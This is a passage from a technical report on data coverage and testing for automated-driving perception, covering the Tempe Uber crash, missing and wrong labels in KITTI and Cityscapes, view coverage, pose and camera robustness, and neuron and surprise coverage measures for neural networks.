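| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
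| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to follow the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways. When a label did last, the software predicted that she would travel along the road like traffic.

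The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB states that the design did not consider jaywalkers. The software might still have predicted her path from her speed and direction, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the braking it was allowed to use to prevent a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The car had still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the software's braking limits.

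The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The sequence of classifications shows that a label list can include both "pedestrian" and "other" and still be unsafe if the software attaches a wrong assumption to each. It doesn't show whether the training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles or labelled them inconsistently.

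Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through the September 2018 version of the software, which classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the change to path prediction may not account for all of the improvement.

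### More classes, or any obstacle?

If a team's list of classes has a gap, the team can add classes, but it can also build a detector that finds any obstacle without classifying it. Salay and Czarnecki argue that such a detector may be enough for avoiding collisions, and they suggest running a conventionally programmed one alongside a learned pedestrian classifier. An obstacle detector can help the car avoid a mattress without having a label for mattresses. It also avoids the work of adding classes, since each new class needs its own examples and creates new boundaries that annotators may disagree about.

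Naming objects helps the car predict what they will do. Salay and Czarnecki note that a planner should treat a pedestrian's next move as unpredictable and drive more cautiously than it would around an object that only follows physical laws. Without names, the car must either drive that cautiously around every bin and bollard or risk driving with too little caution around people.

The Tempe crash offers some support for both sides. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time without a correct label, but its software needed a stable label to predict her path. Measuring her movement independently of her label would have removed much of that need. It therefore seems best to detect and track every obstacle regardless of its label, and to use labels only to make the car more cautious.

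Salay and Czarnecki describe one such arrangement. When the classifier has low confidence, a simple rule takes over and treats any object less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian. The rule would have covered the woman in Tempe, but it would also cause many false alarms. The arrangement also depends on the classifier having low confidence when it is wrong.

### A requirement that an incomplete data set can pass

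Requirements for data sets often specify totals, which say little about the label space. Abbaspour and colleagues give a sample requirement for semantic segmentation: the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, and annotators must have fully annotated every one. If N is the number of images and A the number of annotated images, the data pass when

N ≥ 10,000 and A = N

The test cases vary only the number of images and the number with annotations. A set of 11,000 annotated images passes and one of 9,000 fails. A set of 11,000 also fails if only 9,500 are annotated, so the check would catch a fault that left 1,500 images unannotated.

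Suppose a team has 12,000 annotated images and its car will drive in a city with trams. If "tram" is not on the label list, annotators can mark every tram as "bus" and still annotate every pixel. If "tram" is on the list but the team recorded in a town without trams, the images contain none to mark. In both cases N = A = 12,000 and the data pass. They would also pass if annotators had labelled half the cyclists as background, because the rule counts annotated images without checking the annotations.

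Abbaspour and colleagues use the requirement to illustrate a test method, and elsewhere they mention minimum numbers of unique objects as a normal part of a specification. Another of their sample requirements calls for partly hidden pedestrians, so data meeting both would at least include pedestrians. In their case study, reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the study does not derive that number.

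A better rule would add a condition for each class:

n_c ≥ m_c for every class c in H

Here n_c is the number of different objects with label c, m_c is the minimum for that class, and H is the set of required classes, which the team must take from the hazard analysis because a list drawn from the data would omit trams again. Counting different objects prevents one tram in 300 consecutive video frames from counting as 300 trams. The condition would expose missing and rare classes, but not overlooked or mislabelled objects.

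### How many labels are missing or wrong

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured those errors in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* by re-annotating four widely used data sets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. Annotators searched each image for objects in three rounds, and other annotators drew boxes around the objects found. At least 11 people then classified each object. The table gives the errors as percentages of the original number of labels. The loose count includes objects of any size on which a majority of annotators agreed. The strict count requires a soft label of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels.

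| Error | KITTI, loose | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, loose | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing label | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% includes objects in regions that KITTI's annotators had deliberately marked "don't care", so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. The strict figure is fairer to the annotators but leaves out distant objects. In KITTI's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at roughly 30 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in just over two seconds.

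The figures for wrong classes may be too low because, for most of Cityscapes, the team added missing objects to the old labels instead of relabelling everything. Experts who checked a sample of the original Cityscapes labels estimated that 2.4% had the wrong class, with a margin of 1.9 percentage points. Experts also found that the new annotations still missed 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

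In the earlier study of KITTI pedestrians, which covered 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, Penquitt and colleagues found 97 people with no label and 109 with badly fitting boxes. They counted only clear cases at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions. Together these make up at least 18% of the pedestrians that should have had good labels.

The 2026 study also suggests that networks learn from these omissions. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, had an average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms) of 74.7 on those labels but only 26.7 on the new ones. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left out, because Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions and had not been tuned to KITTI in this way, improved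 from 29.2 to 39.4. The difficulty of detecting small objects could also explain part of YOLOv8-L's drop. On Cityscapes, where fewer labels were missing, YOLOv8-L's score rose from 38.1 to 44.4.

### What automatic checks find

Searching every image again takes a lot of work, so most automatic checks run a detector over the data and flag places where its output disagrees with the labels. Penquitt and colleagues tested several of these checks on the real errors they had found, using the loose count. Reviewing every disagreement in Cityscapes would uncover 99.6% of the errors, but only 1.5% of the flagged boxes, about one in 67, would be real errors.

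The simplest method, which ranks the detections that match no label by the detector's confidence, performed best. At its best setting, it found 44% of the errors in Cityscapes, with 28% of its flags correct, and 62% of those in KITTI, with 57% correct. Three other, more elaborate methods did worse on both data sets, although earlier studies had reported good results for such methods on artificial errors.

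Newer methods may detect label errors better. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on simulated label errors and reports better results than existing methods on both simulated and real errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and found 39 wrong annotations in a KITTI test set, including vans labelled as cars, badly placed boxes and boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden. These are all faults in existing labels, whereas the most common error in the 2026 re-annotation was a missing label.

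Checks that rely on a detector can only flag what the detector finds. In the KITTI pedestrian study, one detector's proposals included at most 186 of 330 missing or misplaced labels, and another's included 260, even when the researchers reviewed the detectors' least confident detections. A detector trained on the same incomplete labels has probably learned to overlook the same objects. A detector limited to the existing label list cannot propose new classes, so a team still has to look for them in its hazard analysis, its "other" label and its road recordings.

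## Covering the views of each class

A count of examples per class does not measure how similar the examples are. A car's cameras record other traffic from roughly the height of a driver's eyes. Most trucks appear from behind in the car's own lane or from the front in the oncoming lane, and nearly all are on their wheels. Most pedestrians are upright and off to one side. A network can train on 50,000 such images of trucks without any that show a truck's roof or underside.

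### The dimensions of a view

A view is one way an object can appear to the sensor. The viewing angle determines which side of the object faces the sensor, and the distance determines how many pixels or lidar points represent it. Posture is how the object is arranged, such as whether a person is sitting or lying down. Occlusion means something else hides part of the object. Truncation means the edge of the image cuts part of it off, as often happens to a pedestrian close to the car's front corner. Teams should record "overturned" as a posture even for a rigid object such as a truck. Tipping a truck over only changes the angle at which a camera sees it, but a list of angles around an upright truck would not include that view.

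Fitting several cameras to a car adds few views of any one object. The cameras mostly point in different directions, so a pedestrian usually appears in only one or two of them. If two cameras are a metre apart, their viewing angles of a person 20 metres away differ by about 3°. The car records many more angles as it drives past, but they all show the same person in the same clothes.

Combining images from several cameras is a separate skill from processing each image. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested vision-language models and found that they can process several images of a scene but struggle to match objects across them and to detect inconsistencies between views.

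### 384 cells for one class

Suppose a team describes pedestrians by eight angles (every 45° around the person), four distance ranges, three occlusion levels and four postures. That gives 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 384 cells for a single class. Recording whether the image truncates the person doubles the number to 768. Adding three kinds of weather and three of light to the original four dimensions would multiply the 384 cells to 3,456. A team that counts only pairs of values from those four dimensions has 128 pairs to cover. Some cells describe real situations but are impossible to label. For example, annotators can rarely tell whether a half-hidden person 80 metres away is sitting or crouching.

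The team then calculates the network's recall in each cell, which is the share of labelled pedestrians that the network detects. If cell c contains n(c) pedestrians and the network's recall there is R(c), recall for the whole class is

R = Σ n(c) R(c) / Σ n(c)

Each cell counts in proportion to its number of examples, so the rarest views hardly affect the result. The invented figures below show this for a test set of 10,000 pedestrians. To keep the table short, it combines all angles and distances.

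| Posture | Fully visible | Less than half hidden | At least half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 6,860 of 7,000 (98%) | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Sitting | 184 of 200 (92%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Crouching | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Lying | 0 of 2 (0%) | No examples | No examples |

The network detects 9,567 of the 10,000 pedestrians, a recall of 95.7% for the class. If it also missed every crouching person, recall would still be 94.9%. Averaging recall across the ten filled groups with equal weight gives 67%, which is a better warning but still leaves out the two empty groups. The team should report an empty group as a gap, because its recall is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

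Each group in the table also combines 32 cells. The 7,000 fully visible, upright pedestrians might include nobody seen from behind at long range, so the team has to check all 384 cells individually. It can do this only for recall, because a false alarm doesn't correspond to a real person and so has no posture or angle.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the view of an object. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, recognised 83% of the renderings when the objects were upright and at ordinary distances. When the researchers chose the rotation and position at random, its accuracy on the median object was 3.09%.

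Many random poses never occur on a road, so the 3.09% figure does not estimate how a car's network would perform. The classifier's sensitivity to small changes is more worrying. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that it classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw. A hill with a 14% gradient tilts a vehicle by 8°. The object detector YOLOv3 also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence.

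Later networks do much better. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 37 networks in which the most robust, a version of EfficientNet, had a failure rate of 14.5% on random poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues ran their own test with 51 objects, each shown upright and in one or two rotated poses. People and models had to choose between the correct name and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On the rotated objects, people scored 98.9% and the best network trained purely for vision scored 70.1%. Among vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, while versions of GPT-4 and Claude did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

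The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated images because they had fooled EfficientNet. On the other half, the best vision network reached 82% accuracy and people were almost perfect. People's accuracy fell close to that of the networks when they saw an image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

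Companies have since replaced all the vision-language models in that test. Gemini's score was already good evidence that neural networks can cope with unusual poses, although a model that answers questions about single images does not have to meet the time limits of a detector in a car. Newer networks still differ in how well they handle changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared networks that extract image features for other software, using scenes with objects such as sinks and stoves. DINOv3 and CLIP held up best as the viewpoint changed, while SigLIP2 and especially TIPS got substantially worse at extreme viewpoints. A detector built on one of these networks will share its weaknesses, so the team building it cannot rely on results for another network.

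Occlusion is a different problem because part of the object is missing from the image. In 2021, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing studied partly hidden pedestrians and found that parallel or expert systems can improve the confidence of predictions, according to the summary in Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023). For example, a detector trained on heads and shoulders could run alongside one for whole bodies and look for people behind parked cars. Higher confidence doesn't guarantee higher recall, so the team would still have to measure recall at each level of occlusion.

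### Crashes into overturned trucks

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 31 May 2026, a box truck overturned on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, and blocked two lanes. A Tesla hit the truck's underside and a driver who had stopped to help, according to WGCU's *Three Naples men dead after car hits overturned truck on I-75* (2026). That driver and two of the Tesla's passengers died.

UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged" and gave a speed of 71 mph before the crash. Companies must report a crash if such a system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the entry doesn't establish that it was still active at impact. Because Tesla withheld the software version and its description of the crash, the public record doesn't show whether the car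 was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, or whether its network recognised the truck. The network may have missed the truck, or the software may have detected it too late in the dark or, as in Tempe, failed to act on the detection.

Two earlier crashes leave similar questions open. In Taiwan on 1 June 2020, a Tesla hit an overturned truck at about 110 km/h. The driver said Autopilot was on, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*, but nobody had analysed the car's data recorder when CleanTechnica's *My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot* (2020) appeared a day later. In Fontana, California, on 5 May 2021, a driver died when his Tesla struck an overturned semi-trailer truck at about 2:30 a.m. Highway authorities said the car may have been on Autopilot, and NHTSA was investigating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver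 in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* (2021).

These reports show that cars encounter overturned trucks at motorway speed, which is enough reason to include that view in a test set. None of them is evidence of a gap in the training data.

### When the cameras move

Moving a camera changes the view of every object at once. One possible training fault that Salay and Czarnecki listed in 2018 is that the camera used to collect the data may point in a different direction from the camera on the vehicle.

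Detectors can perform much worse on recordings from cameras mounted at a different height. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares results for detectors trained on nuScenes and run on recordings from Waymo, whose cameras sit 0.75 metres higher. One detector had a mean average precision of 0.040 for cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same design trained on Waymo's own data scored 0.552. The two data sets differ in more than camera height, so the change of view accounts for only part of the gap.

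Zhu and colleagues separated some of the causes on their own five-camera car. A released detector scored 0.041 for vehicles there, even though it was given the correct position and optics of every camera. Without changing its weights, they corrected one mismatch at a time. Re-rendering the images as the original cameras would have captured them raised the score to 0.200, and correcting for camera height raised it only to 0.207. The detector had originally received images at longer intervals, and restoring that interval in its memory raised the score to 0.420. More than half of the improvement therefore came from timing, which a table of views would not include.

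*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto et al., 2026) compares models that plan the car's path directly from images. The tests used rendered versions of nuScenes scenes in which only the camera position changed. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path.

| Change to the cameras | SparseDrive | World4Drive | VR-Drive |
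|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Tilted by 5° | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Tilted by 10° the other way | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Raised by 1 m | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Lowered by 0.7 m | 1.01 | 5.01 | 0.69 |
| Moved 1 m along the car | 1.27 | 7.10 | 0.72 |

World4Drive was the most accurate of the three with the original cameras but the least accurate in four of the five other conditions, so accuracy from the usual camera position is a poor guide to accuracy from other positions.

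However, path error is an indirect measure of perception. A model that used no images, only the car's own motion, had an error of 0.29 metres in every row, but VR-Drive had a lower collision rate (0.06% to 0.14%, compared with 0.19%).

Hashimoto and colleagues also traced one failure to its cause. Their model, an extension of World4Drive, used the camera positions to calculate where each pixel lay in space. When the cameras were moved along the car, its error was 6.61 metres. When they used the old, now incorrect, positions in this calculation, the error fell to 0.51 metres. The model could handle the new images but not coordinates unlike those in its training data.

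### Filling the gaps

A team can stage missing views on a closed site, with actors who crouch or lie down and a truck tipped on its side. The images come from the real sensor, but staging each view takes work and the same few actors and trucks recur. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, doubt that developers could collect enough images of unusual poses to solve the problem by training. One of the best networks at the time had learned from 300 million images.

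Rendering 3D models makes many views easy to produce, but variety among the objects still matters. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on misclassified poses of their 30 objects in addition to ordinary photographs. Its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects not used in training, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the network had mostly learned the particular objects it was trained on. Similarly, a thousand renderings of one overturned truck could fill every cell for overturned trucks but do little to help the network recognize other overturned trucks. A team should therefore count the different objects in each cell, as it does for each class.

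3D reconstruction software builds a model of a recorded street and renders it from new camera positions. VR-Drive was trained on such views, and its error in the table above never exceeded 0.72 metres. But the test images were rendered too, so VR-Drive may have benefited from training on rendered images.

The transfer from nuScenes to Waymo is better evidence because the test images are real. CoIn3D, a method that retrains the detector with synthesized views, raised the score from 0.040 to 0.381, closing two-thirds of the gap to the detector trained on Waymo. That result is for the whole method, so it is uncertain how much the synthesized views contributed. It also concerns moved cameras, which need only modest changes of angle. Reconstruction can't supply surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the underside of a truck.

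Augmentation, which edits existing images, has the same limit. Mirroring turns a left-facing pedestrian into a right-facing one, so it can fill up to three of the eight angles in the earlier example. Pasting a parked car over someone's legs creates occlusion. Neither edit can show the back of a person photographed only from the front.

### Does every view need examples?

A person facing left is as much a pedestrian as one facing right, so it may seem wasteful to collect both. Salay and Czarnecki give this idea a formal basis. An invariant of a function F is a change g to the input that leaves the output the same:

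F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x

For a pedestrian classifier, g could shift the image by one pixel or add snow. An equivariant is a pair of changes, g to the input and g′ to the output, that correspond to each other:

F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every input x

Mirroring an image does not change whether it contains a pedestrian, but it does change where a detector should place the bounding box. If the image is W pixels wide and the original box runs from column a to column b, the new box runs from W − b to W − a.

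These rules provide labels without manual annotation. Salay and Czarnecki call unseen examples "known unknowns" when their labels follow automatically from the labels of known examples, and they suggest sampling them by augmentation. Automatic labels do not by themselves justify sampling sparsely along every dimension that leaves the class unchanged.

The argument for testing only a few views confuses the correct labels with the network's outputs. Let F* be the function that gives every input its correct label, F the trained network, and g a change of view. Engineers know that F*(g(x)) = F*(x) for pedestrians. To justify sparse testing, they would need to know that F(g(x)) = F(x), which does not follow.

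In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a plain network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 72° either way, then tested it at all angles. Its accuracy fell sharply outside the trained range, although rotating a digit does not usually change its correct label. The exception is 9, which they left out because it looks like a rotated 6. Accuracy also fell sharply for shifts outside the trained range. A network trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately failed on many combinations of the two, so covering each dimension by itself was not enough.

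Their network was very simple. Many vision networks use convolution, which applies the same calculation at every position in order to handle shifts, but this only partly works in practice. Alcorn and colleagues found that moving an object sideways by as little as 2 pixels in the image could make Inception-v3, a convolutional network, fail.

Developers can build other invariances into a network, but Dinh and Deny point out that they must first specify the change mathematically. Augmentation works best when it samples the full range of inputs the network will be used on, which removes the hoped-for saving. Dinh and Deny's method learns the change from examples in a limited range, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant beyond that range, but nobody has shown that such methods can do this on large, complex data sets.

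The argument fails earlier for an overturned truck. Tipping the truck over does not change its class, but an invariant has to be a change to the image, and no calculation on a picture of an upright truck can recover what its underside looks like.

Invariants are still useful for testing because a team can check them without new labels. The team applies a change that should not affect the network's answer, such as mirroring, to its test images and counts how often the answer changes. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 960 of 1,000 images but in only 900 of the mirrored copies, mirroring has caused at least 60 new misses. The team then cannot rely on the invariant and needs examples of both directions.

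## Coverage measured inside the network

A table of conditions or views contains only what somebody thought to list. Some researchers instead measure the activations that test inputs produce inside the network, or where the inputs fall in a feature space learned by another network. Neither approach needs image tags or a written list of conditions.

### Active neurons

A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, call a neuron active if its output exceeds a threshold, and define the neuron coverage of a test set T as

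NCov(T) = (number of neurons active for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons)

For most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) includes a small network that can serve as a worked example. It takes two numbers as input and has two hidden layers of three neurons each, here called A to C and D to F.

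| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | Active (above 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 3 of 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 of 6 |

The first two inputs together activate every neuron except C, so coverage is 5/6, or 83%. Adding the third raises coverage to 100%, though the second and third alone would also reach 100%. With a threshold of 1, all three inputs together reach only 67%, because the outputs of A and C never exceed 1.

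According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can reach close to 100% neuron coverage even in larger networks, so 25,000 images can score hardly higher than 25. Later variants are harder to satisfy. K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range.

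DeepXplore also generates tests. It alters an ordinary image step by step to activate another neuron and, at the same time, make one network disagree with others built for the same task. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left for a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. However, Pei and colleagues acknowledge that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors. Most of the errors DeepXplore finds may come from its search for disagreements.

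### Pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the strict coverage criterion for ordinary software, by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In their "sign-sign" version, two test inputs cover a pair of neurons from adjacent layers if

- the total in the earlier neuron (before ReLU) changes sign between the two inputs,
- no other neuron in that layer changes sign, and
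- the total in the later neuron changes sign as well.

In the small network, the totals in the first layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the input (0.1, 0), and −1, 2 and −1 for (0, −1). Only A changes sign, because the definition counts zero as positive. In the next layer, D goes from 0.8 to −14 and F from −0.4 to 8, so these two inputs cover the pairs A–D and A–F. The other combinations of inputs in the table cover no pairs, because each changes the sign of at least two neurons in the first layer. The three inputs that reach 100% neuron coverage therefore cover only two of the nine pairs, or 22%.

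Three other versions use a large change in value instead of a change of sign for the earlier neuron, the later neuron, or both.

Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and covered between 86.7% and 100% of the sign-sign pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the generated input pairs were adversarial examples, in which the network gave different answers to two almost identical images. The method needs much more computation as networks grow, since two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each already form a million pairs.

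### Surprise relative to the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each test input with the training data. They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for every training input and call these outputs the input's activation trace. They then score each test input by how unusual its trace is compared with the training traces.

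One score estimates how densely the training traces of the same class lie around the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The other uses distances:

DSA(x) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace that the network assigns to the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in another class. If a new "pedestrian" lies 3 units from the nearest training pedestrian, which lies 4 units from the nearest cyclist, the surprise is 3/4 = 0.75.

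To calculate surprise coverage, testers choose an upper limit U, divide the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and find the share of buckets that contain at least one test input's surprise score. With U = 2 and four buckets, scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.75 and 1.8 fall in three of the buckets, so coverage is 75%. The limit is necessary because an irrelevant input, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier, can be arbitrarily surprising.

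Two inputs in the same bucket may have only their surprise scores in common. A pedestrian in fog and a pedestrian carrying a ladder could have the same score, so a test set that included only one of them would still cover the bucket. The measure has worked better for selecting training data. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on extra adversarial examples, choosing examples with a wide range of surprise scores improved accuracy by up to 77.5%. They measured this improvement on artificially altered inputs.

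### Letting a second network find the conditions

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) returns to counting combinations of conditions but uses a variational autoencoder to find the conditions. This network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent dimensions, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. The decoder can reconstruct images well only if the encoder keeps whatever varies between them, such as the position and size of an object. Training also pushes the values of each dimension towards a standard bell curve, so it is easy to calculate which are plausible.

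The procedure has four steps:

1. A filter removes test images that are unlike the training data.
2. The encoder converts the remaining images, and the testers drop any dimension that hardly varies between images.
3. They divide each remaining dimension into intervals that are equally probable under the bell curve.
4. They count the combinations of t intervals that occur in the tests, and divide by the number of plausible combinations.

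In an example with four images of simple shapes, the filter removes one that is entirely black. Five dimensions carry information, each with four intervals, for 20 in total. The other three images fall into 11 of these, so coverage for single intervals (t = 1) is 55%. The decoder can also generate images to fill the remaining nine intervals, and two are enough.

The experiments counted combinations of three intervals. One experiment used images that software had generated from a list of shapes, sizes, angles and positions, so Dola and colleagues knew exactly how the images varied. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding images with a new feature value raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many images without one. This is good evidence that the measure responds more to variety than to the number of images. It did not pass this test for angles, probably because a square looks the same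 after a quarter turn.

The evidence that coverage helps find errors is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of images a network got wrong. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither number could fall. Almost any measure that grows with the test set would have correlated strongly with the number of errors.

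The percentage also depends on the set-up. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals per dimension so that no test set would exceed 80% coverage, and the same images gave different percentages with different autoencoders. To speed up training, they shrank the photographs in their largest data set from 224 to 32 pixels across, which would reduce a pedestrian 40 pixels tall to less than 6. Filtering 10,000 much simpler images took two to three hours, over 99% of the total running time. A faster filter cut the total for one data set from 11,047 seconds to 893.

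The autoencoder also learns its dimensions from the training images, so it has the same weakness as an ODD derived from recordings. If the images include no overturned trucks, there may be no interval for them, and the filter may discard a test image of one before the count begins.

### Comparing one data set with another

Comparing a data set with someone else's recordings can reveal such omissions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares simulated traffic from CARLA with real recordings from Argoverse by representing traffic scenes as graphs with attributes such as vehicle speeds and path lengths. The analysis looks for traffic patterns that are rare or missing in the simulation, that have different speeds or distances there, or that occur together only in the real data. Graph embeddings, which represent similar graphs as similar lists of numbers,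 are meant to find the same gaps in larger scenes.

Such graphs describe traffic but not its appearance, so a simulation could match them perfectly without containing any rain. Embeddings from a large pretrained vision model would capture appearance. A team could embed its own images and a large pool of road recordings, then look for groups of recordings with none of the team's images nearby in the embedding space. The result would depend on the model, since one that handles extreme viewpoints poorly might not separate unusual views properly.

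Someone also has to work out what the images in a gap have in common, and vision-language models can help by naming the conditions they show. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) reports tests of four such models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on camera images from driving. Their recall was 0.73, so they missed about a quarter of the conditions they should have found. According to the paper, this is too low for a car to check its own ODD but good enough for offline audits in which people can correct mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro now have successors, which may do better.

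### Does higher coverage find more errors?

A larger test set usually reaches more neurons and also contains more images that the network gets wrong. Coverage and errors can therefore rise together even if coverage is useless for choosing tests. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a classifier of small photographs. A set of 5,000 images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

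The main study compared only test sets of equal size, with 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, across nine pairs of networks and data sets, including networks for steering a car. The structural measures, which count neurons or sections of their output ranges, generally had at best a weak positive correlation with the share of errors. The density-based version of surprise coverage had a moderate or stronger correlation for more than half of the pairs, but its performance was unstable and its settings were hard to choose. The main study left out sign-sign coverage because it takes too long to calculate for large networks.

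*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven coverage measures, including both versions of surprise coverage, in 210 configurations and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. The evidence on surprise coverage is therefore mixed, while the evidence against counting neurons is fairly consistent.

Bad tests can raise coverage. Random noise may push neurons to values that no road scene would produce, and boundary coverage counts such values. Dola and colleagues cite a study in which inputs from outside the training distribution inflated neuron coverage and its variants. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), Harel and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can correlate negatively with fault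 detection.

Yoo, who helped develop surprise adequacy, also worked on this review, which defends the idea of coverage but criticises one measure of it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that coverage is different from fault detection. A test set of only adversarial images may expose many faults, but it should have low coverage because it leaves most ordinary inputs untested. They also object that most studies use adversarial images to represent faults, although real faults include programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings.

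These are reasonable points, but a team that accepts them can't present high coverage as evidence that few faults remain.

The review also sets minimum requirements for a coverage measure. Adding tests must never lower it, the order of the tests must not matter, and it must have a known maximum. Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary, meets none of these requirements. Outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its developers proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score is then 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments, shuffling the same test images changed the score by up to 10.42%. Neuron coverage meets all three requirements, but a handful of random images can nearly maximise it.

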